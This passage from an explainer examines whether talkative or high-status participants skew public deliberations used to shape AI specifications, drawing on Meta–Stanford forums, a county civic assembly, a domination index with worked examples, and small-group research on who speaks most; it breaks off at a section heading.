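# Conversational dominance in public deliberation about AI values

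## How public deliberation feeds into rules for AI behaviour

In public deliberation about AI values, ordinary people meet to discuss how AI systems should behave, so that a company or public body can use their conclusions when it writes rules. Conversational dominance, an old problem in committees and juries, occurs when a few talkative or high-standing people influence a discussion more than their arguments deserve. If this also happens in public deliberation, rules that a developer presents as reflecting the public's values may give too much weight to the values of confident and well-educated participants.

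The rules are set out in an AI specification, a written document stating how an AI model should behave, which its developer uses in training or evaluating the model. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* (May 2024) presented the first draft of one such document, covering ChatGPT and the interface through which outside programmers use OpenAI's models. Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude plays a similar role. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) describes a mixture of background values and explicit rules, which the company revises as it learns from use and feedback. OpenAI's staff use the Model Spec as a common reference for training and evaluation, and critics outside the company can dispute specific statements in it.

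When developers write a specification, they have to settle questions that engineering facts can't answer, such as whether a chatbot may play a user's romantic partner or how much it should remember between conversations. The answers depend on someone's values, and a developer's staff are a small and unusual group. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) opens with the principle that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Meta gives a more commercial reason for consulting the public, saying that it wants its products to represent the people who use them.

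In *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, Austin (2026) complained that a handful of executives and officials make high-stakes decisions about AI in backroom meetings, without answering to an electorate. She cited a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation. A developer that has consulted a representative group of citizens can at least partly answer that complaint, provided the conclusions reflect the views of the whole group and not just those of its dominant members.

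### Asking people alone, by vote, or in conversation

Developers have consulted the public in three main ways, which differ in how much contact participants have with one another.

In a ranking study, each person works alone and ranks several answers a model could give to the same request. OpenAI's collective alignment study, with over 1,000 people, used this method. Statement voting adds some contact between participants, who write short opinions and vote on each other's. Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI experiment used it in 2023. The Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation that gathers public input on technology, also uses it, including in the ninth round of its Global Dialogues, which had 1,103 participants in 69 countries. A good writer may sway readers in statement voting, but nobody can interrupt or hold the floor.

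People talk to each other live only in small-group discussions, which usually take place in a mini-public, a group of ordinary people who learn about an issue and discuss it. Members are usually chosen by lot to resemble a population. Two formats matter here because they turn discussion into a result in different ways.

In a Deliberative Poll, which the political scientist James Fishkin devised, participants answer a private questionnaire, read and talk in small groups, and then answer the same questionnaire again. The result is their second answers, usually with the change from the first, rather than a joint decision. A citizens' assembly meets over several days and ends in joint recommendations. Members receive briefing materials, hear from presenters, discuss the issue, and then draft proposals and vote on them (University of Wisconsin–Madison, 2026). The recommendations go directly to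 decision-makers, who may respond to them, carry them out or put them to voters.

Despite its risks, conversation can help because many people have no settled view about an AI product that barely exists yet. They need information and objections that would not have occurred to them. Enthusiasm for the format now extends well beyond product design. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, an essay with Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang, Landemore (2026) proposed a citizens' assembly, independent of companies and national governments, on how fast the most advanced AI should develop.

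### The Stanford forums

Meta has run a series of Deliberative Polls, which it calls Community Forums, with Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs. The series began in 2022 with a pilot on climate misinformation and a forum on bullying in virtual reality, and has focused on AI since 2023.

The October 2023 forum dealt with the principles that should guide chatbots. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The polling firm YouGov interviewed more than 16,000 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States, the four countries Meta had chosen. It assigned those who expressed interest either to the event or to a control group, whose members only filled in the two questionnaires. The organisers invited 3,974 people to the event, and 1,545 took part. In the control group, 1,108 people completed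 the surveys.

Over one weekend, the participants discussed 38 policy proposals in small video groups. Some of these concerned whether chatbots should tell users that they are bots, use emotional cues, or discuss topics that some people find offensive. A specification has to answer similar questions. An advisory committee had vetted the briefing materials, which gave arguments for and against each proposal. Between discussions, the groups put questions to panels of experts. Stanford's own software moderated the conversations. It managed the queue of speakers and nudged people who had stayed silent.

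YouGov weighted the answers so that the samples matched each country's population by age, gender and education, and in the United States by race too. Weighting can correct for an unrepresentative mix of participants, but it can't remove the influence of those who dominated the discussion. If a graduate spoke for a third of a session and persuaded the others, the others' answers already reflect that influence before weighting.

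The following year's forum moved from chatbots to AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025) treats it as five independent deliberations, one for each country, with another 1,033 people in the control groups. According to Meta's *Our 2024 Community Forum on Generative AI*, participants supported agents that remember earlier conversations, as long as users could see and control what was going on. They also preferred agents tailored to their culture or region over standard ones.

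In November 2025 several companies shared a forum for the first time. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *People Shaping AI* lists the companies as Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. Their Industry-Wide Forum brought together 503 people from the United States and India. Civil society organisations and academics vetted the briefing materials, and some also sat on the expert panels. Participants favoured AI agents for low-risk tasks. They were wary of medical and financial uses, but more open to them if the agent had to get approval before finalising an action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* adds that participants consistently wanted to know when they were dealing with an agent.

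| Forum | Date | Countries | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, generative AI (chatbots) | October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, United States | 1,545 |
| Meta, generative AI (agents) | October 2024 | India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa, Turkey | 887 |
| Industry-Wide Forum on AI agents | November 2025 | India, United States | 503 |
| Meta, AI wearables | November 2025 | India, United States | 550 |

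Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, announced a 2026 Industry-Wide Forum with more companies and a wider agenda. Stanford does not appear to have published any results from it by early December 2026. The lab's *Understanding AI Adoption*, a page about a July 2026 symposium, lists only the 2025 forum.

Participants' opinions change at these events. Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026), in its report on the wearables forum, compared ten national samples from 2023 to 2025. The share of participants who thought AI had a positive impact on their lives rose from before to after the event in all ten, by between 1.1 percentage points in South Africa and 11.8 in Turkey. Views on particular products also changed, and not always in the industry's favour. Among the 319 Americans at the wearables forum, opposition to AI glasses that automatically determine when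 to record rose from 54.7% to 72.7%. The share who didn't know or didn't answer fell from 13.3% to 3.9%, so some of the new opponents probably started with no opinion.

A control group can show that the event as a whole changed people's minds, but not how much the conversation contributed. Participants read the briefing, listened to experts and talked to each other, while the controls did none of those things. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of a good briefing paper from that of a forceful participant. Chang and colleagues also found that people who used chatbots and people who didn't generally moved toward each other during the 2023 forum. This could happen if both sides listened, but also if everyone deferred to the same few speakers.

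### An assembly that had to agree

The Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI, held in Washington State in the spring of 2026, shows what changes when a group has to produce a joint text. The assembly was writing policy on how the county government should use AI, and no developer had commissioned it to write a specification. Its format is still the nearest thing to a group of citizens drafting rules for AI together.

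The non-profit Civic Genius posted 15,000 letters to random addresses and used a selection tool to draw a representative group from those who replied, according to the National Civic League's *Snohomish County Civic Assembly on AI*. The League, which supported the project, counted 40 residents at the start. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* also gives 40, but Mehr Demokratie's *Civic Assembly develops AI guidelines for local government* gives 29. Dropouts may explain the lower figure. Mehr Demokratie also estimates about 40 hours of work.

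The fullest account is *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026), by a journalist at KNKX, the local public radio station, who sat in on the sessions. It too reports 29 members. The members met over three weekends and received $500 each, plus childcare. They heard from law and IT professors, AI company leaders and a former prime minister of Norway. Then they wrote ideas on paper, stuck them on the classroom walls and added comments to each other's proposals. One group wanted the county to drop any AI system with an error rate above 15%, while others thought the limit should be closer to 5%.

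On the first weekend, Jillian Youngblood, who directs Civic Genius, told the members that some of them had arrived unsure what a large language model was, while others were AI professionals. She added that no one's experience was irrelevant. That was a sensible thing to tell a mixed group, but when knowledge is this uneven, one would expect some people to defer to others.

Members voted anonymously on their phones, and thirty-five recommendations reached the 80% support needed to pass. Proposals with between 50% and 80% went into the final report under the weaker label "broad support". The county council recognised the assembly's work in July, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. Councillors told KNKX they would consider adopting the recommendations into law.

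A proposal that the county should use AI as a tool for employees, and not to replace an entire department or class of job, failed with 79% support. That figure fits 23 votes out of 29, so one more vote would have carried it. In a small assembly with a high threshold, a speaker who changes a single mind can change the outcome. The secret ballot protects members from pressure when they vote, but not during the three weekends of discussion beforehand.

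Jessica Rhodes, who works at an elementary school and came in strongly opposed to AI, complained about the facilitators rather than fellow members. She said they kept cutting off discussion of the environmental impact of data centres. Youngblood replied that they had to keep the group on topic, protect everyone's time and concentrate on what the county controls directly. Rhodes and a few others wrote environmental recommendations in their own time, and the facilitators eventually agreed to print them as an appendix. So facilitators, whose job is to keep a discussion fair, also have power over what it covers.

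Members reported learning from each other. Dhruv Raithatha, a software engineer who hoped AI would make the county more efficient, said he now gave weight to social effects he had not considered. Hillary Moralez had hoped to stop the county's use of AI altogether. She left thinking that was "completely not an option" and understanding better how AI could help with translation. Both may simply have heard good arguments. A news report isn't enough to establish this, and the members couldn't be certain either, since people are often poor judges of why they changed their minds.

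### The worry as an argument

People who worry about dominance in such processes tend to say simply that the loudest participants will end up writing the rules. That conclusion depends on five separate claims.

1. Talk in these groups is unequal, and it follows status, the standing that others grant a person because of sex, race, education, occupation or apparent expertise.
2. Talk and status move other people's judgements beyond what the speakers' reasons and information warrant.
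3. These movements shift the collective result.
4. Facilitation does not remove the shift.
5. The shifted result reaches the specification.

The argument needs all five, and each one could fail while the others stand.

Unequal talk, for instance, is harmless if listeners discount it, and it may even help. When an AI professional in Snohomish explains to a neighbour what a language model is, the neighbour ought to be influenced, and a group that forced everyone to speak for the same amount of time might learn less. The second premise is qualified for this reason. The qualification is also the hardest part of the argument to test, because a researcher has to estimate how far the reasons alone would have moved people.

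How much dominant speakers affect the collective result depends heavily on the format. Meta's forums put people in groups of eight to ten, so the 393 Americans who took part in 2023 would have filled roughly 40 to 50 groups. If a talkative enthusiast pulls one group toward permissive chatbots and a talkative sceptic pulls another away from them, the national average may hardly change. These effects stop cancelling out when the influential people in most groups share a point of view, as they might if graduates both talked more and held different opinions about AI from everyone else. A single assembly of 29 has no other groups to offset a dominant speaker's influence.

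A discussion's facilitator can be a person in the room, a program that manages the queue or, more recently, a language model that helps run the discussion. The fourth premise could be true of only some of these. Any of them may also introduce a bias of its own, which was more or less Rhodes's complaint.

Meta says it uses findings from its public forums to inform product and policy decisions, and that its forum on virtual reality played a direct role in one feature, an automatic aid for muting abusive speech. But "inform" is a loose term, and a company's staff decide which findings to act on and how to word any new rule. A skew in the public's answers may persist, shrink or disappear at that stage.

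The following sections test each premise against evidence. Much of it comes from juries and small-group experiments unrelated to AI, because researchers have been studying who talks and who gives way for far longer than companies have been asking the public about chatbots.

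## What dominance and distortion mean, and how to measure them

To show that talkative or high-standing people have too much influence, a researcher has to say how much would be right, and people who study deliberation have no agreed way to do that. *When citizens met politicians* (2021), a study of Finnish residents and local politicians who discussed a proposed municipal merger, identifies two main definitions of domination. Under one, participants dominate when they take a disproportionate share of the talk. Under the other, socially advantaged members dominate when the group's opinions move toward theirs. The two definitions can easily give different results. For example, four professors may persuade everyone else in a group while saying little.

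### Talk, status, influence and the agenda

Floor share, the fraction of a group's speaking time, turns or words that one person takes, is the easiest thing to measure. In a group of ten, an equal share would be 10%. The choice of unit seems to matter little. Kim's *Do the More Advantaged Dominate Deliberation*, which used logs and transcripts from a 2021 online Deliberative Poll of young Americans, found that speaking time, the number of turns and the number of contributions that gave a reason for or against a proposal were closely correlated (0.94 or more, where 1 would be a perfect match). The people who talked most did not use noticeably more formal, analytical language, which had correlations of only 0.08 to 0.17 with the other three measures.

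Equal shares of speaking time may not be the ideal. *When citizens met politicians* cites the view that participants need equal opportunities to speak, not equal amounts of speech. A speaking queue like the one in Stanford's software offers that opportunity to anyone who presses a button. But a person who expects the others to ignore her may never press it, and in a log of speaking time she will look the same as someone who has nothing to add.

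Status is harder to measure because it depends on how other people regard someone, so researchers mostly use stand-ins. Kim counted men, white participants and the better educated as advantaged, and left out income because the survey had defined it loosely. None of these categories captures apparent expertise, which may matter more than sex or race when the subject is AI. A software engineer at the Snohomish assembly would have had standing that does not appear on a demographic form. Asking members afterwards, in private, how much each of the others seemed to know would be more direct.

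Influence means a change in one participant's judgement caused by another. To approximate it, Kim ranked the members of each group by how much they spoke, how often they gave reasons and how formally they talked. Kim then measured the gap between each participant's starting opinion and that of the top quarter, and tested whether this gap predicted the participant's opinion after the event. Such a link would suggest that vocal members influenced the rest, but it would not show whether they had pressed people into agreement or given them good arguments.

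Control of the agenda is the power to decide what a group discusses, which options it considers and how it words them. Facilitators have this power, as in the Snohomish dispute over data centres. Organisers have it before anyone arrives, since they write the briefing and the questions. Participants can gain it by talking more than others. *When citizens met politicians* notes that an uneven distribution of talk can frame the discussion and give some arguments undue strength. How much this matters depends on the format. In a Deliberative Poll, everyone answers the same fixed questionnaire at the end, whatever their group discussed. In an assembly that drafts its own proposals, an idea can be dropped in the first hour and never be voted on.

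Dominance occurs when floor share, status or control of the agenda gives some participants more influence than their reasons and information warrant. None of the four things described above is dominance by itself.

### The opinion people would hold with unlimited information

Dominance concerns what happens between participants, while distortion is the gap between the result a process gave and the result a fully informed discussion among equals would have given. That second result is hypothetical, so the definition needs to describe what it would look like.

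The most careful one comes from Luskin, Sood and colleagues, in *Deliberative Distortions* (2022). They define a person's "full-consideration" attitude as the opinion she would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection, and they take this to be the opinion that best fits her own values and interests. Two people can therefore have different full-consideration opinions on the same rule. On a scale from 0 (strongly against) to 1 (strongly in favour), if A is a person's present opinion and A* her full-consideration opinion, the appropriateness of the present opinion is

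appropriateness = 1 − |A − A*|

A parent who is at 0.40 on a rule about teenagers and chatbots, but would be at 0.70 if she knew everything relevant, scores 0.70. For a whole group, Luskin and colleagues compare the average opinion with the average of the members' full-consideration opinions. A discussion that narrows this distance has refined the group's opinion, and one that widens it has distorted it. (The comparison of averages is rough. If half the members are far too favourable and half far too hostile, the average may look perfect.)

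Nobody can observe A*, because no participant has ever had unlimited information. Luskin and colleagues say that we never know its value, and they use it only to clarify what "distortion" means. The difficulty is worse than usual with AI because some of the relevant facts do not exist yet, such as what twenty years with an artificial companion does to a person.

Political scientists such as Larry Bartels and Scott Althaus have tried to simulate informed opinion. Roughly, they use survey data to predict how each respondent would answer if they knew as much as the best-informed people of similar age, income, education and so on. The prediction relies on the assumption that well-informed people differ from otherwise similar people only in knowledge. That seems doubtful for AI, because many of the people who know most about it work in the industry or use its products heavily.

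A result can also be distorted without dominance. If the briefing leaves out the main risk of a product, even a group whose members have equal influence will reach a poorly informed conclusion. To isolate the distortion that dominance causes, researchers would need to compare the actual result with what the same people would have concluded, given the same briefing and time, if nobody's voice had carried extra weight. They can't observe that for any particular group, but they can approximate it by randomly assigning similar groups to different conditions.

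### Whose reasons count

The definition of dominance relies on a notion of what someone's reasons warrant. The political theorists Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young argued that the usual notion already favours the privileged.

In *Against Deliberation* (1997), which the civic studies scholar Peter Levine quotes at length, Sanders argues that calls for deliberation ask citizens to speak in a way that is "rational, contained, and oriented to a shared problem". Some citizens have had far more practice at this than others, so they appear to be better democrats before the discussion begins. Anger, and claims made on behalf of a particular group, seem out of place. Sanders also makes a more pessimistic claim, that a group may ignore some people however good their reasons are and however well they express them. This kind of prejudice isn't stated as an argument, so a good argument can't defeat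 it, and lessons in public speaking wouldn't help the people being ignored.

Young distinguished external exclusion, which keeps people out of the room, from internal exclusion, which lets them in but discounts what they say because of how they say it (Chambers 2007, *Public Reason that Speaks to People*). Selection by lot helps with external exclusion but not with internal exclusion. Chambers finds three arguments in Young against treating dispassionate speech as neutral. First, people often adopt a detached tone to disguise a self-interested claim. Second, a standard of neutral speech tends to exclude those who speak in another idiom, who mostly come from less powerful groups. Third, rhetoric can do some good, because a speaker who wants to move a particular audience has to attend to what that audience needs.

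Young had a related worry about the common good. Young writes in *Social Difference as a Political Resource* that some versions of deliberative theory require citizens to set aside local loyalties and particular affiliations and look for what they share. In a forum on chatbots, a blind participant who described how a rule would affect blind users might then seem to be pleading for a special interest, while an engineer who spoke about "users" in general would seem to be reasoning.

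The standard reply is that deliberative theory has changed. Many theorists now count stories, testimony and emotional appeals as legitimate contributions, and Chambers credits Young with much of this change. Kim notes that the latest version of a widely used scheme for scoring the quality of contributions also accepts storytelling as a form of justification.

This answers part of the complaint, but researchers' measures still favor formal argument. At Europolis, a Deliberative Poll held across the European Union, working-class participants gave justifications for their views but got lower quality scores, mainly because they did not mention the global economy. Coders treated mentioning it as a sign of concern for the common good. Kim's count of reasons came from a program first trained on presidential debates, and Kim concedes that the resulting measure is narrow. A more generous theory of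 speech also does not resolve Sanders's pessimistic claim, since a group that ignores a cleaner's arguments can ignore her stories too.

Levine instead replies that privileged people are good at giving reasons, but are also the ones who can refuse to give any. An autocrat can say "Because I said so", and ordinary people have long demanded reasons from rulers who would rather not give them. A discussion where nobody is expected to give reasons might therefore suit the powerful even better than one where reasons are expected.

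The "reasons and information" in the definition of dominance therefore have to include testimony about what a rule would do to someone. Otherwise, a researcher who saw a group change its view after a moving personal account, and found no formal argument in the transcript, would wrongly attribute the change to undue influence.

### The domination index

Since A* is out of reach, Luskin and colleagues measured something they could observe, the direction in which a group's average opinion moves. One of them, Fishkin, devised the Deliberative Poll, so they were testing a format in which he has a stake. For a group discussing one issue, their domination index is

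D = (group mean after − group mean before) × R

R is +1 if the advantaged members' average started above the group's average, and −1 if it started below. This makes movement toward the advantaged members positive, whichever end of the scale they favour. The authors call a positive D "domination" and a negative D "opposition". If the advantaged members' average starts exactly at the group's average, D is undefined, because the group can't move toward a position it already holds.

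They applied the index to men, people with above-median education, people with above-median income, and people with all three advantages. They calculated the medians from each event's participants because advantage is relative, and a salary that is high in one town or decade is ordinary in another.

Suppose ten people discuss a proposed rule allowing a chatbot to act as the romantic partner of any adult who asks. Four have degrees and count as advantaged. These four start at an average of 0.80, and the other six at 0.50. After the discussion, the four average 0.75 and the six average 0.65.

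- Group mean before: (0.4 × 0.80) + (0.6 × 0.50) = 0.62
- Group mean after: (0.4 × 0.75) + (0.6 × 0.65) = 0.69
- D = (0.69 − 0.62) × 1 = +0.07

The group would shift by 0.07 if seven of its ten members each moved up by a tenth of the scale.

If all members moved the same fraction of the way toward the group average, with each person's opinion counting equally, the average would stay at 0.62 and D would be zero. The four graduates would have to move more than the other six, because they are a minority and further from the average. If the graduates dropped by 0.05, as in the example, the six would rise only to about 0.53, but they rose to 0.65. Something besides equal averaging must have happened, and it could have been deference or a good argument.

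*Deliberative Distortions* also gives two alternative indices, which use the movements of the two subgroups separately. Write M_d for the change in the disadvantaged members' average and M_a for the change in the advantaged members' average, with the scale turned so that the advantaged start higher. Here M_d = +0.15 and M_a = −0.05. If d is the fraction of the group who are disadvantaged, D is the weighted sum of the two changes:

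D = d × M_d + (1 − d) × M_a = (0.6 × 0.15) − (0.4 × 0.05) = 0.07

The simpler alternative drops the weights, so that each subgroup counts as one bloc whatever its size:

D′ = ½ (M_d + M_a) = ½ (0.15 − 0.05) = 0.05

This matters when one side of a group is much larger than the other. In one of the paper's examples, a fifth of the members are disadvantaged. They move 0.4 toward the advantaged members, who move 0.2 toward them. D is −0.08 because most of the members it averages over are advantaged, but D′ is +0.10 because the disadvantaged members move further.

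The other alternative compares how far each side moved:

D″ = ½ (|M_d| − |M_a|) × Q = ½ (0.15 − 0.05) × 1 = 0.05

Q is +1 if the disadvantaged moved toward the advantaged and −1 if they moved away. D′ and D″ are equal when the two subgroups move in opposite directions, as they do here, and differ only when both move the same way. In that case, D″ is positive if the disadvantaged moved further toward the advantaged side than the advantaged did.

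D measures how much the group's overall opinion shifted toward the advantaged, D′ measures the shift with the two camps given equal weight, and D″ comes closest to measuring which camp gave way. Luskin and colleagues prefer D because the opinion of the whole group is what matters in democratic theory. That seems right for AI specifications too, since a developer who consults the public will usually look at the group's overall opinion. M_d and M_a are more useful side by side than any single number made from them for working out who yielded to whom.

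### Cases that strain the definitions

The index measures movement but not its causes, so different events can produce similar scores. The first row of this table shows the group already described, and the other rows show groups that start with the same opinions.

| What happened | Four advantaged | Six others | Whole group | D | D′ | D″ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides moved closer | 0.80 → 0.75 | 0.50 → 0.65 | 0.62 → 0.69 | +0.07 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
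| A briefing persuaded everyone | 0.80 → 0.90 | 0.50 → 0.70 | 0.62 → 0.78 | +0.16 | +0.15 | +0.05 |
| A forceful member of the six argued against the rule | 0.80 → 0.60 | 0.50 → 0.40 | 0.62 → 0.48 | −0.14 | −0.15 | +0.05 |
| A talkative member kept another option off the list | 0.80 → 0.80 | 0.50 → 0.50 | 0.62 → 0.62 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the briefing case, all ten members read the same balanced paper before the discussion and found it convincing. No member influenced another, yet D is more than twice as high as in the first row. The graduates may have started higher and had less to learn because they already knew some of the facts. The reading moved the others part of the way to the graduates' starting position.

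The forceful opponent is the reverse case, in which one man without a degree talks over everyone and wears them down. This is dominance by any ordinary standard, but D is strongly negative because the researcher has labelled his category disadvantaged. Sorting people by sex, education or income can detect only the dominance that follows those lines. D″ is +0.05 in three of the four rows, so it doesn't help to tell the stories apart.

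The index can also give an odd score when a group overshoots. Luskin and colleagues mention a group that starts at 0.7, with its advantaged members at 0.6, and ends at 0.3. The group scores +0.4 because it moved in the direction of the advantaged members, but it ends three times as far from their starting opinion as it began.

In the last row, a talkative member has persuaded the group early that a ban on companion chatbots for teenagers is off topic, so nobody drafts one. Opinions on the adult rule don't change and D is zero, as it would be if the member had said nothing. Because D compares answers to the same question before and after, it can't account for an option that members were never asked about. To detect this kind of control, organisers could ask members privately, before they meet, which options they would like to consider, and then check whose suggestions the group kept.

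A zero can also mislead because people arrive with opinions that unequal societies have already shaped, through the press, the workplace and advertising. If the six non-graduates had absorbed the graduates' enthusiasm for chatbots years earlier, the group's average could stay the same during the discussion and still be far from its full-consideration opinion.

D tells us little about distortion. In the worked example, D is +0.07 whatever the value of A*, the members' full-consideration average. If we invent a value of 0.72 for A*, the discussion moved the group from 0.10 away from A* to 0.03 away, and improved its opinion. If we use 0.55 instead, the discussion moved the group from 0.07 away to 0.14 away, and made its opinion worse.

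### When the talkative person knows more

Now suppose the group is discussing whether a chatbot should tell anyone who asks how much of a medicine to take. One member, a nurse, takes 30% of the speaking time, three times an equal share, and by the end most of the others have moved toward her view. She has told them how often patients misread labels and what people do at night when no pharmacy is open. It would be wrong to call this dominance just because she talked a lot.

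The objection applies generally, because talkative people may be influential because they know more. There is some evidence for this. *When citizens met politicians* cites research by Alice Siu in which the best-informed participants produced the best arguments. In Kim's data, people who spoke for longer also gave more reasons, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 on the two days. That is weaker support than it looks, since anyone who speaks for longer has time to give more reasons, good or bad. The high correlation also makes it hard for a researcher who only observes a discussion to tell whether the amount of talk or the number of reasons influenced listeners.

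The nurse knows more than the others about how people misuse medicines, but her training gives her no special authority on whether adults should be free to take that risk, which is a question of values. Listeners who rightly trust her on the facts may keep deferring to her on values, without anyone noticing that the subject has changed. Questions about AI behaviour nearly always mix facts and values, so this is probably the most common form of dominance among well-meaning people.

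To tell learning from deference, Luskin and colleagues look at the pattern over many groups. They argue that if social pressure drives opinion change, most groups should move toward the views of the advantaged. If people weigh the merits, the direction should depend on what was wrong with their opinions beforehand. Careful thought should move opinion away from the advantaged where inequality and one-sided media had pulled it toward them, but might move it toward them where inattention had kept it near the middle. They guess that these forces are about equally strong, so honest deliberation should produce a positive D about half the time.

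The interpretation of D depends on that guess. If inequality outside the room is the stronger force, weighing the merits would give a negative D, social pressure inside the room would give a positive one, and the two could cancel. An average near zero, like the one found in 21 Deliberative Polls, would fit that explanation as well as the study's own. A high positive average would also be hard to interpret, because good briefings could produce it.

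Knowledge tests can also help distinguish learning from deference. If participants' opinions shift but they can neither answer factual questions better than before nor explain what changed their minds, deference becomes the more likely explanation. But a test covers only what its writer thought to include, so it can miss what a participant learned from a neighbour's story.

Experiments can do better by giving randomly chosen groups the same briefing, letting some talk freely while others take equal turns, and comparing their answers. Any consistent difference would be an effect of how talk was distributed. It would not show which result was closer to the truth, and questions of value have no established correct answer to check against. This is one reason to look at experiments on tasks that do have a correct answer. Another design would have some people take part in the full discussion and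 give others an anonymous written list of the arguments it produced. If both sets of people changed their views equally, the arguments probably caused the change. If the live groups changed more, the difference could be due to pressure, but also to the chance to ask questions.

The cleanest test keeps the words the same and changes the speaker, so the content can't explain any difference in how people respond. The political scientist Edana Beauvais ran an experiment that varied the speaker's sex. According to *When citizens met politicians*, participants were more willing to revise their opinions after a man's counterargument than after an identical one from a woman.

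The design would need one more step for the nurse, because her job is information about how far to trust her. Some listeners would hear her remarks attributed to a nurse and others would hear them attributed to a shop assistant. All of them would then estimate how often patients misjudge a dose and say how much risk adults should be free to take. The job title ought to affect their estimates. If it also changed their views on acceptable risk, they would be giving her influence that her knowledge does not justify.

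## Who speaks most, and why

The first premise is that some members of a discussion group talk far more than others, and that the people who talk more tend to have higher status. Researchers had good evidence of unequal talk by the early 1950s. The link with status is less uniform, varying with the kind of status, the voting rule and whether people speak or type.

### The participation curve

Robert Freed Bales, a social psychologist at Harvard, ran the first major research programme on how people interact in face-to-face groups. *Comment on "The Distribution of Participation in Group Discussions"* (1971) describes his method. He hired college students who needed part-time work to discuss ambiguous problems, while trained observers recorded who made each remark, to whom, and what it contained. When researchers rank members of such groups by how often they spoke, their shares of the remarks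 usually fall steeply from one rank to the next.

In 1952, Frederick Stephan and Elliot Mishler published a simple formula that roughly fitted the student discussion groups they had observed at Princeton. Each person's share is a constant fraction of the share of the person ranked just above:

p_i = a × r^(i−1)

Here p_i is the share of the person ranked i, a is the share of the most talkative member, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how steeply the shares fall. Since the shares in a group of n people must add up to 1,

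a = (1 − r) / (1 − r^n)

For a group of eight, about the size of those in Meta's forums, an illustrative r of 0.7 gives a = 0.3 / 0.942, or about 0.318.

| Rank | Share of talk | Minutes in an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.8% | 19.1 |
| 2 | 22.3% | 13.4 |
| 3 | 15.6% | 9.4 |
| 4 | 10.9% | 6.6 |
| 5 | 7.6% | 4.6 |
| 6 | 5.4% | 3.2 |
| 7 | 3.7% | 2.2 |
| 8 | 2.6% | 1.6 |

An equal share would be 12.5%, or seven and a half minutes. In this group, the three most talkative members take 70% of the time and the four quietest together take 19%. These shares are sensitive to r. When r is 0.9, the most talkative member takes only 17.6% of the time and the quietest takes 8.4%.

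In 1965, William Horvath described a process that would produce this curve. In it, the members have an unspoken order of precedence. Whenever the floor is free, the first person takes it with probability 0.3. If she stays silent, the second person takes it with the same probability, and so on down the order, returning to the top if nobody speaks. Over many turns, this gives the shares in the table.

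The formula is only a rough description. Kadane, Lewis and Ramage (1968), in *Stochastic Theories of Participation*, compared Horvath's model with several alternatives, and most of the more restrictive models failed their statistical tests. Sorting people by how much they spoke also makes some slope inevitable. If eight people were equally likely to take each of 200 turns, the busiest would typically take about 16% of the turns and the quietest about 9%.

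The curve also doesn't show who speaks most. The worry about AI specifications depends on these being consistently the same kinds of people, rather than talkers scattered at random through the population.

### How status could become speaking time

The main explanation for why some people might speak more than others is expectation states theory, which the sociologist Joseph Berger and his colleagues developed from the 1950s onward. They wanted to explain, among other things, why Bales's students sorted themselves into talkers and listeners despite starting out as near equals.

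When strangers discuss whether a chatbot should give legal advice, they want a good answer but know almost nothing about each other, so they look for clues about whose suggestions are worth hearing. A visible trait such as sex, age, accent or job title becomes a clue if it differs between members and their society associates it with ability. Berger and colleagues argued that people treat such a trait as relevant unless something shows them that it isn't. The group may therefore listen respectfully to a surgeon's views on chatbots even if she knows nothing about chatbots.

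Each member uses the available clues to estimate roughly how useful everyone's contributions will be, including their own. Clues closely tied to the task count for more, so a lawyer would outrank the surgeon here. Members do most of this without thinking about it.

Because of these expectations, people ask the lawyer what she thinks. She also volunteers more readily, because she too expects to be useful. The others let her finish but interrupt the cleaner. The next speaker responds to the lawyer's point, and if she and the cleaner disagree, the cleaner is more likely to back down. By the end, the group has heard a lot from the lawyer and little from the cleaner, which seems to confirm what everyone expected.

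The theory also implies that the same trait can matter more on some topics than others. Karpowitz, Mendelberg and Shaker, whose experiment is described below, cite research in which people saw men as more competent than women in discussions of subjects they considered masculine, including politics. People probably see AI policy as masculine too, because it involves both politics and technology.

### Talking and perceived leadership

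Causation may also run the other way, with people gaining status because they talk. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes the "babble hypothesis", the idea that speaking more can make a person look more like a leader. In the strongest form of the hypothesis, only the quantity of talk matters, not its quality.

In *Testing the Babble Hypothesis*, MacLaren, Yammarino and colleagues (2020) criticised earlier tests of whether speaking time predicts who emerges as leader. Some experiments had restricted how participants could communicate or what they could find out. More natural studies had not always controlled for participants' traits or roles, so a clever or outgoing person might have both talked more and looked like a leader. When MacLaren and colleagues adjusted for intelligence, personality and gender, and for the possibility that other causes of leadership also made people talk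 more, speaking time still predicted who emerged as leader.

That is good evidence for a weaker version of the hypothesis. It doesn't show that listeners ignore quality, since a speaker's intelligence is only a proxy for how good her remarks were. The news site Silicon Canals also points out that when a group gets one member to talk more by asking him questions or waiting for his reply, his speaking time partly reflects status he already had. Statistical adjustment can't remove every such effect.

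Andrew Loignon led a follow-up, *Signaling with babble?* (2025), that used a different task. According to Silicon Canals, 38 teams with more than 190 members in total simulated a climb of Mount Everest, and people who spoke more on average again looked more like leaders. Loignon and his colleagues also suggest that gender gaps in leadership may come partly from how listeners interpret speech, not only from how much each person speaks. If so, a facilitator who gave men and women equal speaking time would not necessarily give them equal standing.

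Looking like a leader is also different from changing anyone's mind, which is the subject of the second premise.

### Five people and two voting rules

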